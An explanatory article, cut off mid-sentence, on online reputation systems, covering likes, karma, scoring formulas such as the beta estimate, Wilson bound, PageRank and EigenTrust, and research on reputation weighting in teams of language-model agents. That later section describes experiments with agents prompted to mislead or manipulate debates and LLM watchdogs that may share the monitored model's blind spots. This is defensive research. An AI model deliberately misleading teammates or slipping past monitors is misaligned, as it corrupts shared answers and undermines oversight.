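# Reputation systems in online communities: likes, dislikes and follower counts as signals of standing

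## What a reputation system is

A reputation system is a set of rules by which an online community collects ratings of its members, combines them, shows the result and attaches consequences to it. Auction sites, question-and-answer forums and social networks all use one in some form. The familiar visible parts are likes and dislikes (many sites call them upvotes and downvotes), follower counts, and karma, a running total of the votes that a member's posts and comments have received. An *agent* is any account, run by a person or a program, that acts in the community and that others judge. An AI agent is one that a language model runs, and a rater is an agent that gives a like, a dislike, a follow or some other rating. An agent's reputation is what the community believes about it based on its past conduct.

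Suppose a new agent joins a question-and-answer forum that runs on Apache Answer, an open-source program for such sites, and uses the point rules on Apache Answer's *Reputation* page. The agent starts with 0 points and gets 1 for activating its account. It then answers a question about a database that keeps dropping its connection. One reader likes the answer, which raises the agent's total to 11, and three more likes raise it to 41. The asker accepts the answer, which adds 15 points. Two readers then downvote it because they think the advice is risky. The agent loses 2 points for each downvote, and the two readers each lose 1 point. The agent now has 52 points.

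The votes were about one answer, but the 52 points belong to the agent. When it answers an unrelated question next week, readers who never saw the database thread will see a number beside its name that a newcomer doesn't have. On some sites, reputation also affects visibility. On daily.dev, a site for software developers, a higher reputation makes an agent's posts and comments more visible, according to the guide *Reputation explained*, although anyone can read, vote, comment and post without it. Had the first readers disliked the database answer, the agent would have lost few points, because downvotes take nothing away once an Apache Answer total has fallen below 1, so an agent with a terrible first week looks much like one that has just arrived.

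### The four steps

Every reputation system collects ratings, combines them, shows the result and acts on it. Sites differ widely in how they do each step.

Collecting ratings starts with deciding who may rate whom. In *Trust Management Through Reputation Mechanisms*, Zacharia and Maes (2000) compared the systems of the 1990s on this point. On eBay, buyers and sellers rated each other, while on OnSale, a rival auction site, only buyers did the rating. Credit agencies gathered reports from lenders. One labelling scheme for web content asked publishers to rate themselves, an obvious weakness because untrustworthy publishers are unlikely to label themselves as such. A vote-based forum has looser rules. Almost any member can rate almost any post with one click, without having dealt with its author, whereas an auction rating came from someone who had just bought or sold something.

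A reputation system combines many ratings into one figure. eBay added them up, and Amazon averaged them for its auctions. Reddit, a large American site with thousands of topic forums, subtracts a comment's downvotes from its upvotes, according to PsyPost. The choice of formula matters more than it seems to, and some sites keep it vague, on purpose or for convenience. Reddit tells users in a help text, quoted by Android Authority, that karma only approximates the upvotes they have received.

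Communities usually show the result as one public number next to a name or a post, but a system can also show different people different numbers. GroupLens, a 1994 system for rating articles on Usenet (a network of discussion groups older than the Web), grouped readers by how they had rated the same articles and calculated a separate average for each group. There is some evidence that personalised ratings work better. Mui (2002), in *Computational Models of Trust and Reputation*, compared them with a single global score on simulated data and real film ratings, and found the global score inferior wherever members had rated each other's choices often enough. Most communities still show a global score because it is much simpler and a new member has no rating history to personalise from.

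Then a person or a program acts on the figure. *Reputation Systems* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2000) defines such a system as one that collects, distributes and aggregates feedback about past behaviour. It leaves buyers to act on that feedback, which suited auction sites. On a forum, the software acts on much of the feedback itself by ranking posts, so that a low score pushes a post down the page before most members have judged it for themselves.

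### Why strangers need one

People who deal with each other repeatedly learn what the other is like, and each knows that the other can retaliate for bad treatment. The political scientist Robert Axelrod called this second effect the shadow of the future. Neither effect exists between strangers who will never meet again, and Resnick and colleagues point out that the temptation to cheat and disappear then outweighs the reason to behave well. A reputation system addresses this by letting one encounter affect later ones with different partners. A seller may never see a given buyer again, but other buyers will see that buyer's rating when they decide whether to bid.

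Mui opens with an example from David Hume, in which two farmers have corn that ripens on different days. Both would gain by helping each other, but neither can count on the other to return the help, so they work alone and each loses part of the harvest. Contracts and courts are the formal solution, but they work badly in online communities, which are vast, nearly anonymous, easy to enter and leave, and spread across countries with different laws. Reputation partly makes up for this in two ways. People can learn about a stranger before dealing with them, and those who break trust are punished by losing standing that would have been worth something later.

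In a market, a lack of such information hurts honest sellers too. Buyers who can't tell good sellers from bad ones offer everybody a low price, so the good sellers leave and the bad ones remain. The economist George Akerlof called this the "market for lemons". People in a discussion forum risk wasted time and mistaken beliefs rather than money, but the problem is similar. Zacharia and Maes observe that a newcomer to a busy mailing list doesn't know how seriously to take each participant, and the old members don't know how seriously to take the newcomer. A reputation attached to each author would at least help readers decide what to read first.

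Resnick and colleagues set out three properties that a reputation system needs, as a minimum, to operate effectively:

- "Long-lived entities that inspire an expectation of future interaction". If the agent with 52 points plans to leave tomorrow, or can come back under another name at no cost, the 52 gives it no reason to behave.
- "Capture and distribution of feedback about current interactions", in a form that people can still see later. Offline this is expensive, which is why only a few bodies such as restaurant guides ever did it well. Online it takes a click, provided that members bother to click.
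- "Use of feedback to guide trust decisions." Ratings that nobody consults change nothing, however accurate they are.

According to the same article, these systems "shouldn't work in theory". People have little reason to spend effort on rating strangers and good reason to avoid giving bad ratings, and sellers can be expected to find ways to cheat. Yet the systems seemed to perform reasonably well. The main evidence is the high rate of successful trades on eBay, along with some studies in which well-rated sellers of coins and computer chips got better prices. The price studies are stronger evidence, because eBay itself credited its feedback scheme for the successful trades, and most of those sellers might have been honest without it.

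### What a like, a dislike and a follow record

A like records that one rater approved of one post. It does not show why the rater approved or what the author's other posts are like. The rater may have liked the post because it was correct, funny, kind, or on their side of an argument.

A dislike is even vaguer. It may mean that the post is false, that it is rude, that it belongs somewhere else, or that the reader disagrees, but the author sees the same minus one. Joel Spolsky, a co-founder of the programmers' site Stack Overflow, wrote in *A Dusting of Gamification* (Joel on Software, 2018) that a downvote "feels like a slap in the face", especially when the person who gets it doesn't understand why or doesn't agree. He conceded that the site's voting had made many people unhappy.

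Platforms publish instructions about what a vote should mean, but members mostly don't follow them. Graham and Rodriguez (2021), in *The Sociomateriality of Rating and Ranking Devices on Social Media*, analysed more than half a million Reddit comments that mention upvoting or downvoting, and found that users rarely treat votes as the platform intends and instead make and enforce their own rules. The study covered comments about voting rather than the votes themselves, and people who complain about votes may not be typical voters. Still, a vote count is unlikely to have a fixed meaning when members disagree about what a vote means.

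The discussion forum LessWrong tried to fix the ambiguity by splitting the vote. *Thoughts on voting as approve/disapprove and agree/disagree*, a contribution to the forum, argues that many members upvote only what they agree with, which gives a strong advantage to arguments for conclusions people already hold, while the most valuable comments are probably the rigorous ones that challenge them. It discusses having separate votes for approval and agreement, with only approval counting towards karma. LessWrong later adopted this for comments. Members can still withhold approval from comments they disagree with, but they can also express disagreement without affecting karma.

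A follow differs from both kinds of vote because it applies to an account rather than a single item, and it is a request to see more. The instructions in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) required AI agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents only, to upvote every post and comment they genuinely found interesting, then follow any agent whose content they had upvoted multiple times. An upvote therefore meant interest in one item, and a follow meant repeated interest in one author. Neither depended on accuracy. Human followers have more varied motives. People follow accounts they admire, accounts they find ridiculous, and competitors they want to watch, and each of these adds one to the same count.

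### Reputation, image and trust

A reader who knows an agent's score may still think the score is wrong. *Repage* (Sabater, Paolucci and Conte, 2006), which builds on a theory that Conte and Paolucci published in 2002, distinguishes an agent's image from its reputation. An agent's *image* is what one rater believes about it, good or bad, against some standard. Its *reputation* is the evaluation that circulates about it. Someone who accepts that an agent has a bad reputation accepts only that people speak badly of it. They can say "I like that guy, but others say he is a cheater" without contradiction, and can pass the rumour on without believing it. A reputation can therefore spread through a group in which most members think it undeserved.

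According to the theory, an opinion becomes a reputation when people can no longer trace it to the particular people who hold it. When several known agents share a view of someone, a listener can ask each of them why. Once the talk has spread far enough, most members will confirm that it exists, but nobody can list who started it or who believes it. Giardini, Conte and Paolucci (2017) add that people acquire a reputation this way whether or not they want one or know they have it.

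A vote total works similarly to gossip and is faster. Each like on the database answer began as one reader's own image of the post, but a stranger sees only the total of 52, without the names or reasons behind it. The comparison is imperfect because voters are at least supposed to have read the post, whereas a gossip may be repeating something third-hand.

The three researchers designed their program, Repage, so that software agents hold image and reputation separately. They worried that agents that simply adopt what others say have no judgment of their own, and that agents that pass on only what they personally believe soon stop the flow of useful information. Repage can store a good image and a bad reputation for the same partner without treating the mismatch as an error, and it gives more weight to direct experience than to what others report.

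Trust is different again, because it involves a decision. Jøsang (2007), in *Trust and Reputation Systems*, separates two meanings of the word. One is an estimate of reliability, meaning the probability a person assigns to another doing something on which the first person's welfare depends. The other is the willingness to depend on someone or something in a given situation, even though it may end badly. Jøsang's example is an old, worn rope. In a fire drill, a person asked to climb down it from a third-floor window will sensibly refuse. In a real fire, the same person will use it because there is no other way out, even though they think the rope is no more reliable than before.

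A reader might likewise think the database answer 80 percent likely to be right, try the fix on a test machine, and refuse to run it on the server that holds the company's accounts. Reputation informs the estimate, but the decision also depends on what the reader could lose. First-hand knowledge can outweigh reputation. Jøsang contrasts "I trust you because of your good reputation" with "I trust you despite your bad reputation", which makes sense whenever the speaker knows something first-hand that the community doesn't. In most online encounters, people have no such knowledge and have to rely on the public number.

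That number also combines an agent's standing on different subjects. Zacharia and Maes treat reputation as having many dimensions, so a Unix expert may deserve great confidence on Linux and rather little on Microsoft's systems. A single karma total can't show this difference, so 52 points earned on databases will appear beside the same agent's advice on tax.

### From auction sites to AI agents

Most of these ideas were in place by the end of the 1990s. They came from auction sites, which used them for trade, and from GroupLens, which used them to deal with the problem of too much to read. By 2000, Resnick and colleagues could list reputation schemes for online retailers, self-declared experts, product reviewers and stock-market analysts.

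Software agents also used reputations early on. Kasbah, a research marketplace at MIT described in 1996, let users create agents to bargain over books and CDs, each with a target price, a limit and a deadline. The reputations of the people behind the trades were major inputs to how the agents behaved. Over the following decade, researchers designed agents that would evaluate one another as well, as in Repage, mostly for simulated or experimental markets.

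Meanwhile, forums made voting an everyday habit. Reddit opened in 2005 and Stack Overflow in 2008, and vote counts on such sites had less to do with fraud. In Joel on Software, Spolsky explains Stack Overflow's points mainly as a way to show appreciation, since people who work hard on an answer like to know that it made a difference to somebody.

Moltbook, a Reddit-style network that opened in late January 2026, applies the voting rules of human forums to AI agents largely unchanged. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) describes its members as personal assistants, coding agents and other tools that take part alongside their regular work. According to *How do AI agents talk about science and research* (2026), each upvote adds one point to an agent's karma and each downvote takes one away, while humans may only watch. Unlike in Kasbah, AI agents both cast the votes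 and carry the resulting reputations. However, *Form Without Function* (2026) found that the votes are a poor indicator of the quality of what the agents post.

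## Turning votes and follows into a score

The 52 points in the database example came from a formula that Apache Answer's developers chose. A different formula can rank the same agents differently from the same votes. Suppose agent A has 9 likes and 1 dislike, agent B has 90 likes and 30 dislikes, and agent C is new and has 1 like. Four well-known scoring rules put these agents in three different orders.

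| Rule | A (9 likes, 1 dislike) | B (90 likes, 30 dislikes) | C (1 like) | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net score | 8 | 60 | 1 | B, A, C |
| Share of likes | 0.90 | 0.75 | 1.00 | C, A, B |
| Beta estimate | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.67 | A, B, C |
| Lower end of the 95% Wilson interval | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.21 | B, A, C |

### Net score and share of likes

The net score, used on Reddit, is likes minus dislikes. It takes no account of how many people had the chance to vote. Item A, with 9 likes and 1 dislike, scores 8, while item B, with 90 likes and 30 dislikes, scores 60. B scores higher mostly because 120 people rated it and only ten rated A, although a quarter of B's raters disliked it and only a tenth of A's did. *How Not To Sort By Average Rating* (Miller, 2009) gives a similar case, in which an item with 600 likes and 400 dislikes scores 200 and one with 5,500 likes and 4,500 dislikes scores 1,000,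 although 60% of raters liked the first and only 55% liked the second.

Miller calls ranking members by net score simply wrong, which seems a little strong. If a site's owners want to know whose departure would disappoint the most members, the member with the highest net score is a fair answer. But if a reader wants to know whose next post is likely to be good, the net score can mislead, because it also depends on the size of the audience.

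The share of likes, meaning likes divided by all votes, corrects for audience size but creates a worse problem because it ignores the number of votes. An agent whose only vote is a like, possibly from a friend, gets the same share as one with a hundred likes out of a hundred votes. The share therefore works only when every agent has plenty of votes. On most sites the majority have very few, so ranking by share tends to put near-unknowns at the top.

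Both rules also leave out readers who did not vote. Miller points out that many people who find something mediocre don't bother to rate it, so a lack of votes is evidence about a post's quality. Likes per view would capture some of this. Suppose 12 people read A's posts and 4,000 read B's. Then A pleased three in four readers and B about one in 44, a much bigger gap than in any row of the table. But view counts are noisy, because they include people who scrolled past a post without reading it.

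### The beta estimate

Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, start from a probability. Imagine that each agent has some fixed chance of pleasing the next rater. Before any votes arrive, every value of that chance between 0 and 1 is equally plausible. Each like makes the high values more plausible, and each dislike makes the low ones more plausible. The result is a curve that statisticians call a beta distribution, and its average gives the score:

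$$\frac{\text{likes}+1}{\text{likes}+\text{dislikes}+2}$$

The rule amounts to starting every agent with one imaginary like and one imaginary dislike. A newcomer with no votes scores 0.5, and an agent with seven likes and one dislike scores 8/10, or 0.8. The single most plausible value for the second agent is 7/8, the plain share of likes, so the beta estimate pulls the share towards 0.5. It lowers C's perfect record to 0.67 but barely changes B's.

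The article also gives the score on a scale from −1 to 1. To adjust for audience size, it divides the net score (likes minus dislikes) by two more than the total number of votes. On this scale, A gets 0.67, B gets 0.49 and C gets 0.33.

The formula can take more than plain votes as input. Jøsang and Ismail let a rater split one rating into, say, half a like and half a dislike for a partly satisfactory deal. They also let ratings of valuable transactions count for more, so that a seller can't build a good reputation from trivial sales. A forum could likewise give different weights to votes on a long technical answer and votes on a one-line joke, but somebody would have to choose those weights.

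The formula treats votes as independent pieces of evidence. Jøsang and Ismail state this requirement, giving the example that the same feedback should not be counted twice. Forum votes break it whenever members vote a certain way because earlier members did. B's 90 likes might then carry no more information than 20 independent ones, but the formula would still count all 90 as independent.

### The Wilson interval

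Miller's own recommendation is more cautious. Take the observed share of likes, work out the range in which the true share plausibly lies given so few or so many votes, and use the bottom of the range as the score. Edwin B. Wilson published the mathematics in 1927. With $\hat p$ for the observed share, $n$ for the number of votes and $z = 1.96$ for a 95 percent interval, the lower end is

$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}-z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)+\frac{z^2}{4n}}{n}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

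Miller describes the result as a lower bound that the true share has a 95 percent chance of exceeding. But a z-value of 1.96 leaves 2.5 percent in each tail, so the chance is nearer 97.5 percent.

For an agent with only likes, the formula simplifies to $n/(n+3.84)$. C, with one like, scores 1/4.84, or 0.21. C would need eight likes in a row to pass B, whereas under the beta estimate a second like is enough (0.750 against 0.746). A also loses its lead over B, because luck can affect a result from ten votes much more than one from 120.

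Miller devised the method for a site that generated Chuck Norris-style jokes about a professor, and Reddit, Yelp and Digg have since adopted it. It suits reputations less well than "best of" lists, where featuring a bad item is embarrassing and overlooking a good newcomer does little harm. An agent with 40 likes and 60 dislikes gets 0.31 and would rank above C, even though most of its raters disliked it and nobody has disliked C. An agent with no votes gets 0 in Miller's code, compared with 0.5 under the beta estimate, so a site that hides low scorers would also hide newcomers unless it treated them separately. Three years later, in *Bayesian Average Ratings*, Miller addressed the problem of few ratings with a score based on ideas similar to the beta estimate, and called it much more flexible.

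The beta estimate and the Wilson bound differ mainly in how they score an unknown agent, which the beta estimate places in the middle of the scale and the Wilson bound places at the bottom.

### Letting old votes fade

All four rules give a like from three years ago the same weight as one from this morning. The beta estimate does so because it assumes that an account's chance of pleasing people never changes, an approach that ElSalamouny et al. (2009) call a static model. But people change, accounts change hands, and an AI agent can change overnight when its owner switches its language model.

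eBay's early remedy was a cut-off, with a member's reputation being the sum of ratings over the last six months. Jøsang and Ismail use a gradual one. They multiply the running totals of likes and dislikes by a forgetting factor $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, each time a new vote comes in, and then add the new vote:

$$\text{likes}_{\text{new}} = \lambda\cdot\text{likes}_{\text{old}} + (1\text{ or }0)$$

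The total for dislikes works the same way. With $\lambda = 1$ every vote keeps its full weight, and with $\lambda = 0$ only the latest vote counts. The site needs to store only the two totals.

With $\lambda = 0.9$, A's beta estimate depends on the order of the ten votes. If the one dislike came first, the estimate is 0.84, about the same as without forgetting. If the dislike came last, the estimate drops to 0.77.

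The drawback of forgetting is that it discards good evidence along with stale evidence. At $\lambda = 0.9$ the weights of all past votes can never add up to more than 10, so B's 120 votes, which were the main thing in its favour, count for no more than ten fresh ones. A factor closer to 1 keeps more of the record, but the score then reacts more slowly when an agent starts behaving badly. No single value suits both a steady agent and an erratic one. Jøsang and Ismail suggest setting the factor according to how quickly the agents are likely to change, which a site may not know.

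Their factor also depends on the number of votes, not on elapsed time. An agent that has been silent for two years, and so has received no new votes, keeps the same score.

### Scores that weigh the rater

The scores described so far count every rater equally. This affects follower counts most. A follow has no negative counterpart, so there is no positive share or Wilson interval to calculate, and the only thing left to examine is who the followers are.

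Suppose six accounts follow A, and nobody follows any of the six. Two accounts follow B, and each of those two has five followers. Each follower follows just one account, and A and B follow nobody. A ranks above B by follower count, six to two.

PageRank reverses the result. Brin and Page, in *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*, introduced it to the public in 1998 as part of a prototype called Google. They wanted to rank web pages by the links pointing to them, much as scholars count citations, but with links from important pages counting for more. Reading "follows" for "links to", the score of account A is

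$$PR(A) = (1-d) + d\left(\frac{PR(T_1)}{C(T_1)} + \dots + \frac{PR(T_n)}{C(T_n)}\right)$$

Here $T_1$ to $T_n$ are A's followers, $C(T)$ is the number of accounts that $T$ follows, and $d$ is a damping factor that Brin and Page usually set to 0.85. At that setting, each account passes on 85 percent of its score, split evenly among the accounts it follows, and every account also gets a small fixed amount.

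An account that nobody follows scores only the fixed amount, 0.15, which is counted here as one unit. A has its own unit plus 0.85 units from each of its six followers, for a total of 6.1. B has only two followers, but each of them has five followers and so scores 1 + 5 × 0.85 = 5.25 units. B therefore scores 1 + 2 × 0.85 × 5.25, or about 9.9 units, which is more than A.

Dividing by $C(T)$ matters a good deal here. If B's two followers each followed one more account, B would get only half of what they pass on. Its score would fall to about 5.5, and A would again have the higher score. A follow from someone who follows thousands of accounts adds almost nothing to a score, however famous that person is. That seems sensible for links and mostly sensible for follows, since some accounts follow everyone in the hope of being followed back.

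Because each score depends on others, a computer can start with any set of scores and apply the formula repeatedly until the numbers settle. Brin and Page reported that scoring 26 million pages took a few hours on a medium-sized workstation. They explain the scores by describing a person who clicks links at random and, at each page, has a 15 percent chance of getting bored and jumping to a random page instead. The more often this person reaches a page, the higher its score. They also note that a single link from Yahoo's home page, which was then a hand-picked directory, could make a page worth a look, because Yahoo's editors were unlikely to link to rubbish.

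Using PageRank to score accounts assumes that a follow is a recommendation. People who follow an account to laugh at it raise its score just as admirers do, and prominent people raise it a lot. PageRank also doesn't account for dislikes.

### EigenTrust and the honest rater

EigenTrust handles negative ratings, after a fashion. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, designed it in 2003 for file-sharing networks, where strangers' computers swap files directly and some of them hand out fakes. Each computer, or peer, rates every download as satisfactory or unsatisfactory. Peer $i$'s raw trust in peer $j$, written $s_{ij}$, is the satisfactory downloads minus the unsatisfactory ones, which is a private net score. EigenTrust then cuts negative values to zero and scales the rest so that each rater's trust adds up to 1:

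$$c_{ij} = \frac{\max(s_{ij},0)}{\sum_j \max(s_{ij},0)}$$

Suppose a rater has had nine good downloads and one bad from A, three good and one bad from B, one good and five bad from C, and has never dealt with D. Subtracting bad downloads from good gives 8, 2, −4 and 0. Replacing the negative value with 0 and dividing each value by the total gives A a score of 0.8, B 0.2, and C and D 0.

The scaling prevents a rater from handing out unlimited trust by inflating its numbers, but it also loses information, as Kamvar and colleagues admit. C, who cheated the rater five times, gets the same value as D, a stranger. The values are also relative, so a rater who knows only two mediocre peers gives each 0.5, just as it would if both were excellent.

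The global score then works much as in PageRank:

$$t_i = (1-a)(c_{1i}t_1 + \dots + c_{ni}t_n) + a\,p_i$$

Each rater's opinion counts in proportion to the rater's own global score $t$. PageRank gives everybody an equal base share of the score, but the last term here gives that share only to a short list of peers whom the operators trust from the start, such as the network's founders. The constant $a$ sets how much the list matters. A rater who does not yet trust anyone is treated as trusting the peers on the list. In a simulation with 1,000 peers, the scores settled in fewer than ten rounds of calculation. The list mainly serves to limit how much groups of peers can gain by rating one another highly, and the scheme's resistance to false accounts depends heavily on choosing the list well.

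Kamvar and colleagues justify weighing raters this way by arguing that peers who are honest about the files they provide are likely to be honest about their ratings too. This is plausible for file sharing, where spotting a broken file takes little skill, but less convincing for a forum. Someone who writes excellent database answers is probably a good judge of other database answers, but they may not be a good judge of tax advice or read carefully before voting.

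Jøsang and Ismail avoid this problem in principle, because their version discounts a rater's reports according to a separate opinion of that rater's advice. Suppose the reader has taken the rater's advice eight times and found it good every time, and the rater now reports nine good dealings with A and one bad. After discounting, the report counts as 3.6 good dealings and 0.4 bad. The proportion is still nine to one, but the report now carries the weight of four dealings instead of ten. The report counts for nothing if the reader has no experience of the rater's advice, or has had eight bad tips from the rater and no good ones.

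Kolonin (2019), in *Generalized Reputation Computation Ontology and Temporal Graph Architecture*, describes a reputation system for social networks that weights votes by the rater's own reputation and counts older votes for less. Kolonin ran the system on data from Steemit, a blogging site built on a blockchain, and compared the scores with blacklists kept by administrators and volunteers and with lists of well-known large accounts. In a chart of five accounts from each group over three months, the scores of the blacklisted accounts fell quickly, while those of the well-known accounts fell slowly or held up. The chart covers only ten accounts, and being well known is a poor stand-in for being credible, so it suggests little more than that the system can pick out accounts that have already been blacklisted.

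### Own experience, witnesses and role

PageRank and EigenTrust produce a score that is the same for everyone. Researchers who built trading agents in the early 2000s mostly wanted each agent instead to decide whether to deal with another using all the information it had, including their past dealings.

In Yu and Singh's (2002) *An Evidential Model of Distributed Reputation Management*, an agent that has dealt with a partner before relies on its own record of the partner's latest responses. An agent without such a record looks for witnesses by asking its neighbours, who either answer or refer it to someone else, up to six steps away.

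One model divides belief about a partner into three parts that add up to 1: belief that the partner is trustworthy, belief that it is untrustworthy, and a remainder that the evidence does not settle. For a newcomer, all the belief is in the remainder. If one witness puts 0.8 on trustworthy and leaves 0.2 unsettled, and another puts 0.9 on trustworthy and leaves 0.1 unsettled, the standard rule for combining such reports gives 0.98 trustworthy and 0.02 unsettled. An agent goes ahead if its belief that the partner is trustworthy exceeds its belief that the partner is untrustworthy by at least a threshold the agent chooses. The combined figure of 0.98 is justified only if the witnesses had separate dealings with the partner, and it would be badly wrong if both were repeating the same story.

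Yu and Singh argue that this separates a bad reputation from no reputation, which they think a Bayesian score such as the beta estimate cannot do. They are right only if a site publishes just the average, since a newcomer and an agent with 50 likes and 50 dislikes both score 0.5. The full beta curve is flat for the newcomer and sharply peaked for the other agent, and Jøsang and Ismail show how to turn it into the same three parts of belief, disbelief and uncertainty.

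Regret goes further in separating sources of evidence. *REGRET*, by Sabater and Sierra, adds what they call the social dimension of agents to the kind of rating model already used in electronic commerce. In its developed form, the model has an individual part, based on the agent's own dealings, and a social part for when those are too few. The social part includes witness reports and what an agent can expect from the partner's place in the community. If the partner is an official auctioneer, or works for a company whose other staff have behaved well, that role is some evidence.

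Regret also treats reputation as having several dimensions, as Zacharia and Maes did, and arranges them in a hierarchy. A user might define a good seller as one who delivers on time, charges a fair price and sells good-quality products, with a weight for each. The agent keeps a separate reputation for each quality and combines them when it needs an overall reputation. Somebody who cares only about delivery can set the other weights to zero.

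FIRE, which Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt published in full in 2006, uses an agent's own experience, witness reports and roles to rate a potential partner, and adds references that the partner has collected from its past customers. These references are easy to obtain but flattering, because the partner chooses which ones to present. For each source, FIRE calculates a score between −1 and 1, giving recent ratings more weight, and a reliability that rises with the number of ratings and how well they agree. The final score is an average of the source scores, weighted by their reliability and by how much the agent's owner cares about each source.

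Suppose a reader's own experience with A scores −0.5, while witnesses rate A at 0.8. If the owner gives the reader's experience twice the weight of the witnesses' ratings, and both are equally reliable, the average is −0.07, and the reader will probably go elsewhere despite A's good reputation. A forum that displays karma shows everyone the same number, so the reader has to remember the bad experience and take it into account separately.

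These models never became common on public sites, partly because they need data that forums rarely record, such as who dealt with whom and how the dealings turned out. A program that works with a few others can easily record all of this.

### Teams of language models

In 2025 and 2026, researchers began using reputation scores in teams of AI agents that work on the same problem. When an agent submits a piece of work, another language model judges it, and that verdict replaces users' likes and votes in formulas that are often twenty years old.

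Lou, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *DRF*, have each agent in a team propose a solution and then mark the others' solutions out of 100, but never its own. An agent's mark for the round is an average in which raters with a higher reputation count for more. The weights are gentle. Reputations run from 0 to 1, and the formula raises $e$ (about 2.72) to the power of the reputation, so the most trusted rater possible counts only 2.7 times as much as the least trusted. If the mark reaches a threshold for the task, the agent's reputation $r$ rises towards 1:

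$$r_{\text{new}} = r + \alpha\, w\,(1-r)$$

Here $w$ is the mark, evidently as a fraction, and $\alpha$ is 0.1. An agent that starts at 0.5 and receives a mark of 0.85 rises to about 0.54. For marks below the threshold, the printed formula subtracts $0.1\,w\,r$, so an agent at 0.5 would lose 0.025 for a mark of 0.5 but only 0.005 for a mark of 0.1. But according to the article's text, lower marks bring larger drops, so the formula is probably a misprint.

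DRF differs most from a forum in how it chooses agents for the next task. It adds to each agent's reputation a bonus that shrinks the more often the team has used that agent. After 30 selections in all, an agent used once gets a bonus of 2.6 and one used ten times gets 0.8, a gap larger than any possible difference in reputation. Uncertainty therefore raises an agent's score, the opposite of its effect under the Wilson bound. Trying unknown members early helps a team that will work through many tasks, but a list that readers will see once is better without unknown entries.

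With three agents chosen from a pool of 18, DRF solved 92.9 percent of the problems in HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, against 88.3 percent for the best rival system. On logic puzzles, with five agents chosen, it scored 70.5 percent against 66.2. But the pool was artificial. Every agent ran on the same model, DeepSeek-R1, with prompts instructing some to give mostly wrong answers and others to be precise. Agents told to give wrong answers are easier to detect than agents that are slightly worse than they look.

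*Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes RAPS, a system built on the beta estimate with a forgetting factor. Each agent keeps its own table with three beta estimates for every other agent, and there is no public score. The first estimate summarises direct experience of that agent's work. The second measures how reliable the agent is as a witness, a distinction EigenTrust lacks. The third combines the two kinds of evidence. In Repage's terms, these tables hold images more than reputations.

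In Li and colleagues' system, the evidence comes from a watchdog, typically a language model, that reads each incoming message and records 1 for misbehaviour, such as a factual error or a misused tool, and 0 otherwise, so a high average is bad. Agents can also ask witnesses, and compare their reports with what they already believe. If the two differ by too much, allowing for how uncertain each is, the report counts against the witness. This filters out many lies, but it will sometimes also exclude an honest witness that was the first to notice a good agent had started misbehaving.

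The test of RAPS used MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and included agents instructed to mislead.

| Team | With reputation | Without reputation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 truthful | 88.2% | 86.9% |
| 4 truthful, 1 misleading | 87.6% | 83.7% |
| 3 truthful, 2 misleading | 84.3% | 69.3% |
| 2 truthful, 3 misleading | 83.0% | 33.3% |

The reputation part adds about one percentage point among honest agents and fifty when misleading agents are in the majority. The watchdogs ran on the same underlying model as the agents they watched, so they may tend to miss the mistakes that the model tends to make. Deliberately misleading reasoning is probably not a hard test of that weakness.

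In *MiniRep*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) doubt that a good past record should carry so much weight. They study debates in which several agents answer one question and the system merges the answers. In their example, ten agents must find the centre of a circle. Seven correctly answer (3, −1), and three malicious agents with excellent records answer (3, 1). A vote weighted by reputation returns the wrong answer if the three agents' records together outweigh those of the other seven.

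The MiniRep paper gives two reasons why classical reputation systems transfer badly to debates between AI agents. An eBay buyer sees what one seller delivered, but a debate shows only the merged answer, not what each agent contributed. A manipulated debate can also end in an answer that looks reasonable. MiniRep therefore examines each agent's answer before counting it. A small language model estimates whether the answer is correct, and other checks look for signs of manipulation and for agreement with the other answers. MiniRep uses these results to adjust the weight the agent would get from its record. To enforce the independence requirement from 2002, it also caps the combined weight of agents that run on the same underlying model, since ten copies that agree are closer to one opinion than to ten.

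Zhang and colleagues compared MiniRep with the beta estimate, EigenTrust, two other reputation systems and some simpler rules, including an equal-weight majority vote. On competition mathematics problems, MiniRep got 66.75 percent right with no attackers, and the best alternative got 59.25. Under attack, MiniRep got 61.95 percent and the best alternative 54.37. Results on other tasks were mixed. With no attackers, MiniRep did slightly worse than the best alternative on a set of programming problems and on one of two measures of emotion labelling. Each set had only 100 tasks, and the agents' answers were fixed in advance with no debate, so gaps of a point or two don't mean much.

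When all the agents were honest, the equal-weight majority vote beat every classical reputation score on three of the four measures. Under attack, the beta estimate or EigenTrust did best among the alternatives on all four. Like the figures for RAPS, this suggests that weighting agents by their record helps mainly when some of them are trying to do harm.

Scoring agents on judged work instead of likes removes several of the problems in the table of A, B and C. Every piece of work gets a verdict, so missing votes are no longer a problem, and an agent can't pull ahead just by having a larger audience. A verdict also has a clearer meaning than a like, to the extent that the prompt defines it well. The scores still depend on the quality of the judge. Forum raters make different mistakes, which partly cancel out, but when a single model does all the judging, its blind spots affect every score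 in the team.

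## Popularity and credibility

An agent's *popularity* is how many others approve of it, follow it or pay attention to it. Its *credibility* is how likely its statements are to be true and its conduct to be reliable. The beta estimate, the Wilson bound and PageRank all measure popularity, some more rigorously than others, but people who look at a score often want to know about credibility.

An account can be popular without being reliable. One that posts animal facts might have two million followers even though it invented one fact and got another half right, because the posts are fun and few followers mind the errors. A retired bridge inspector who comments on photographs of cracked concrete might have 300 followers and have made two mistakes in ten years. Somebody worried about a crack should ask the inspector, but the animal account would score higher on every count the site shows.

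Like and follower counts accurately show how many people liked a post or follow an account, but many readers mistakenly treat them as a reason to believe what they read. In a UNESCO survey of 500 online content creators in 45 countries, published as *Behind the Screens* (2024), about four in ten said they judged the credibility of online information mainly by its likes and shares.

### From votes to belief

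Inferring credibility from popularity has some mathematical basis. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet showed that a majority can be far more reliable than its individual members. If 101 readers vote separately on whether an answer is correct, and each has a 60 percent chance of being right, the majority is right about 98 percent of the time. But if each reader has only a 40 percent chance, the majority is right about 2 percent of the time, so a large group of poor judges does worse than one poor judge.

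A reader who goes from "this agent has a high score" to "this agent is probably right" relies on four premises:

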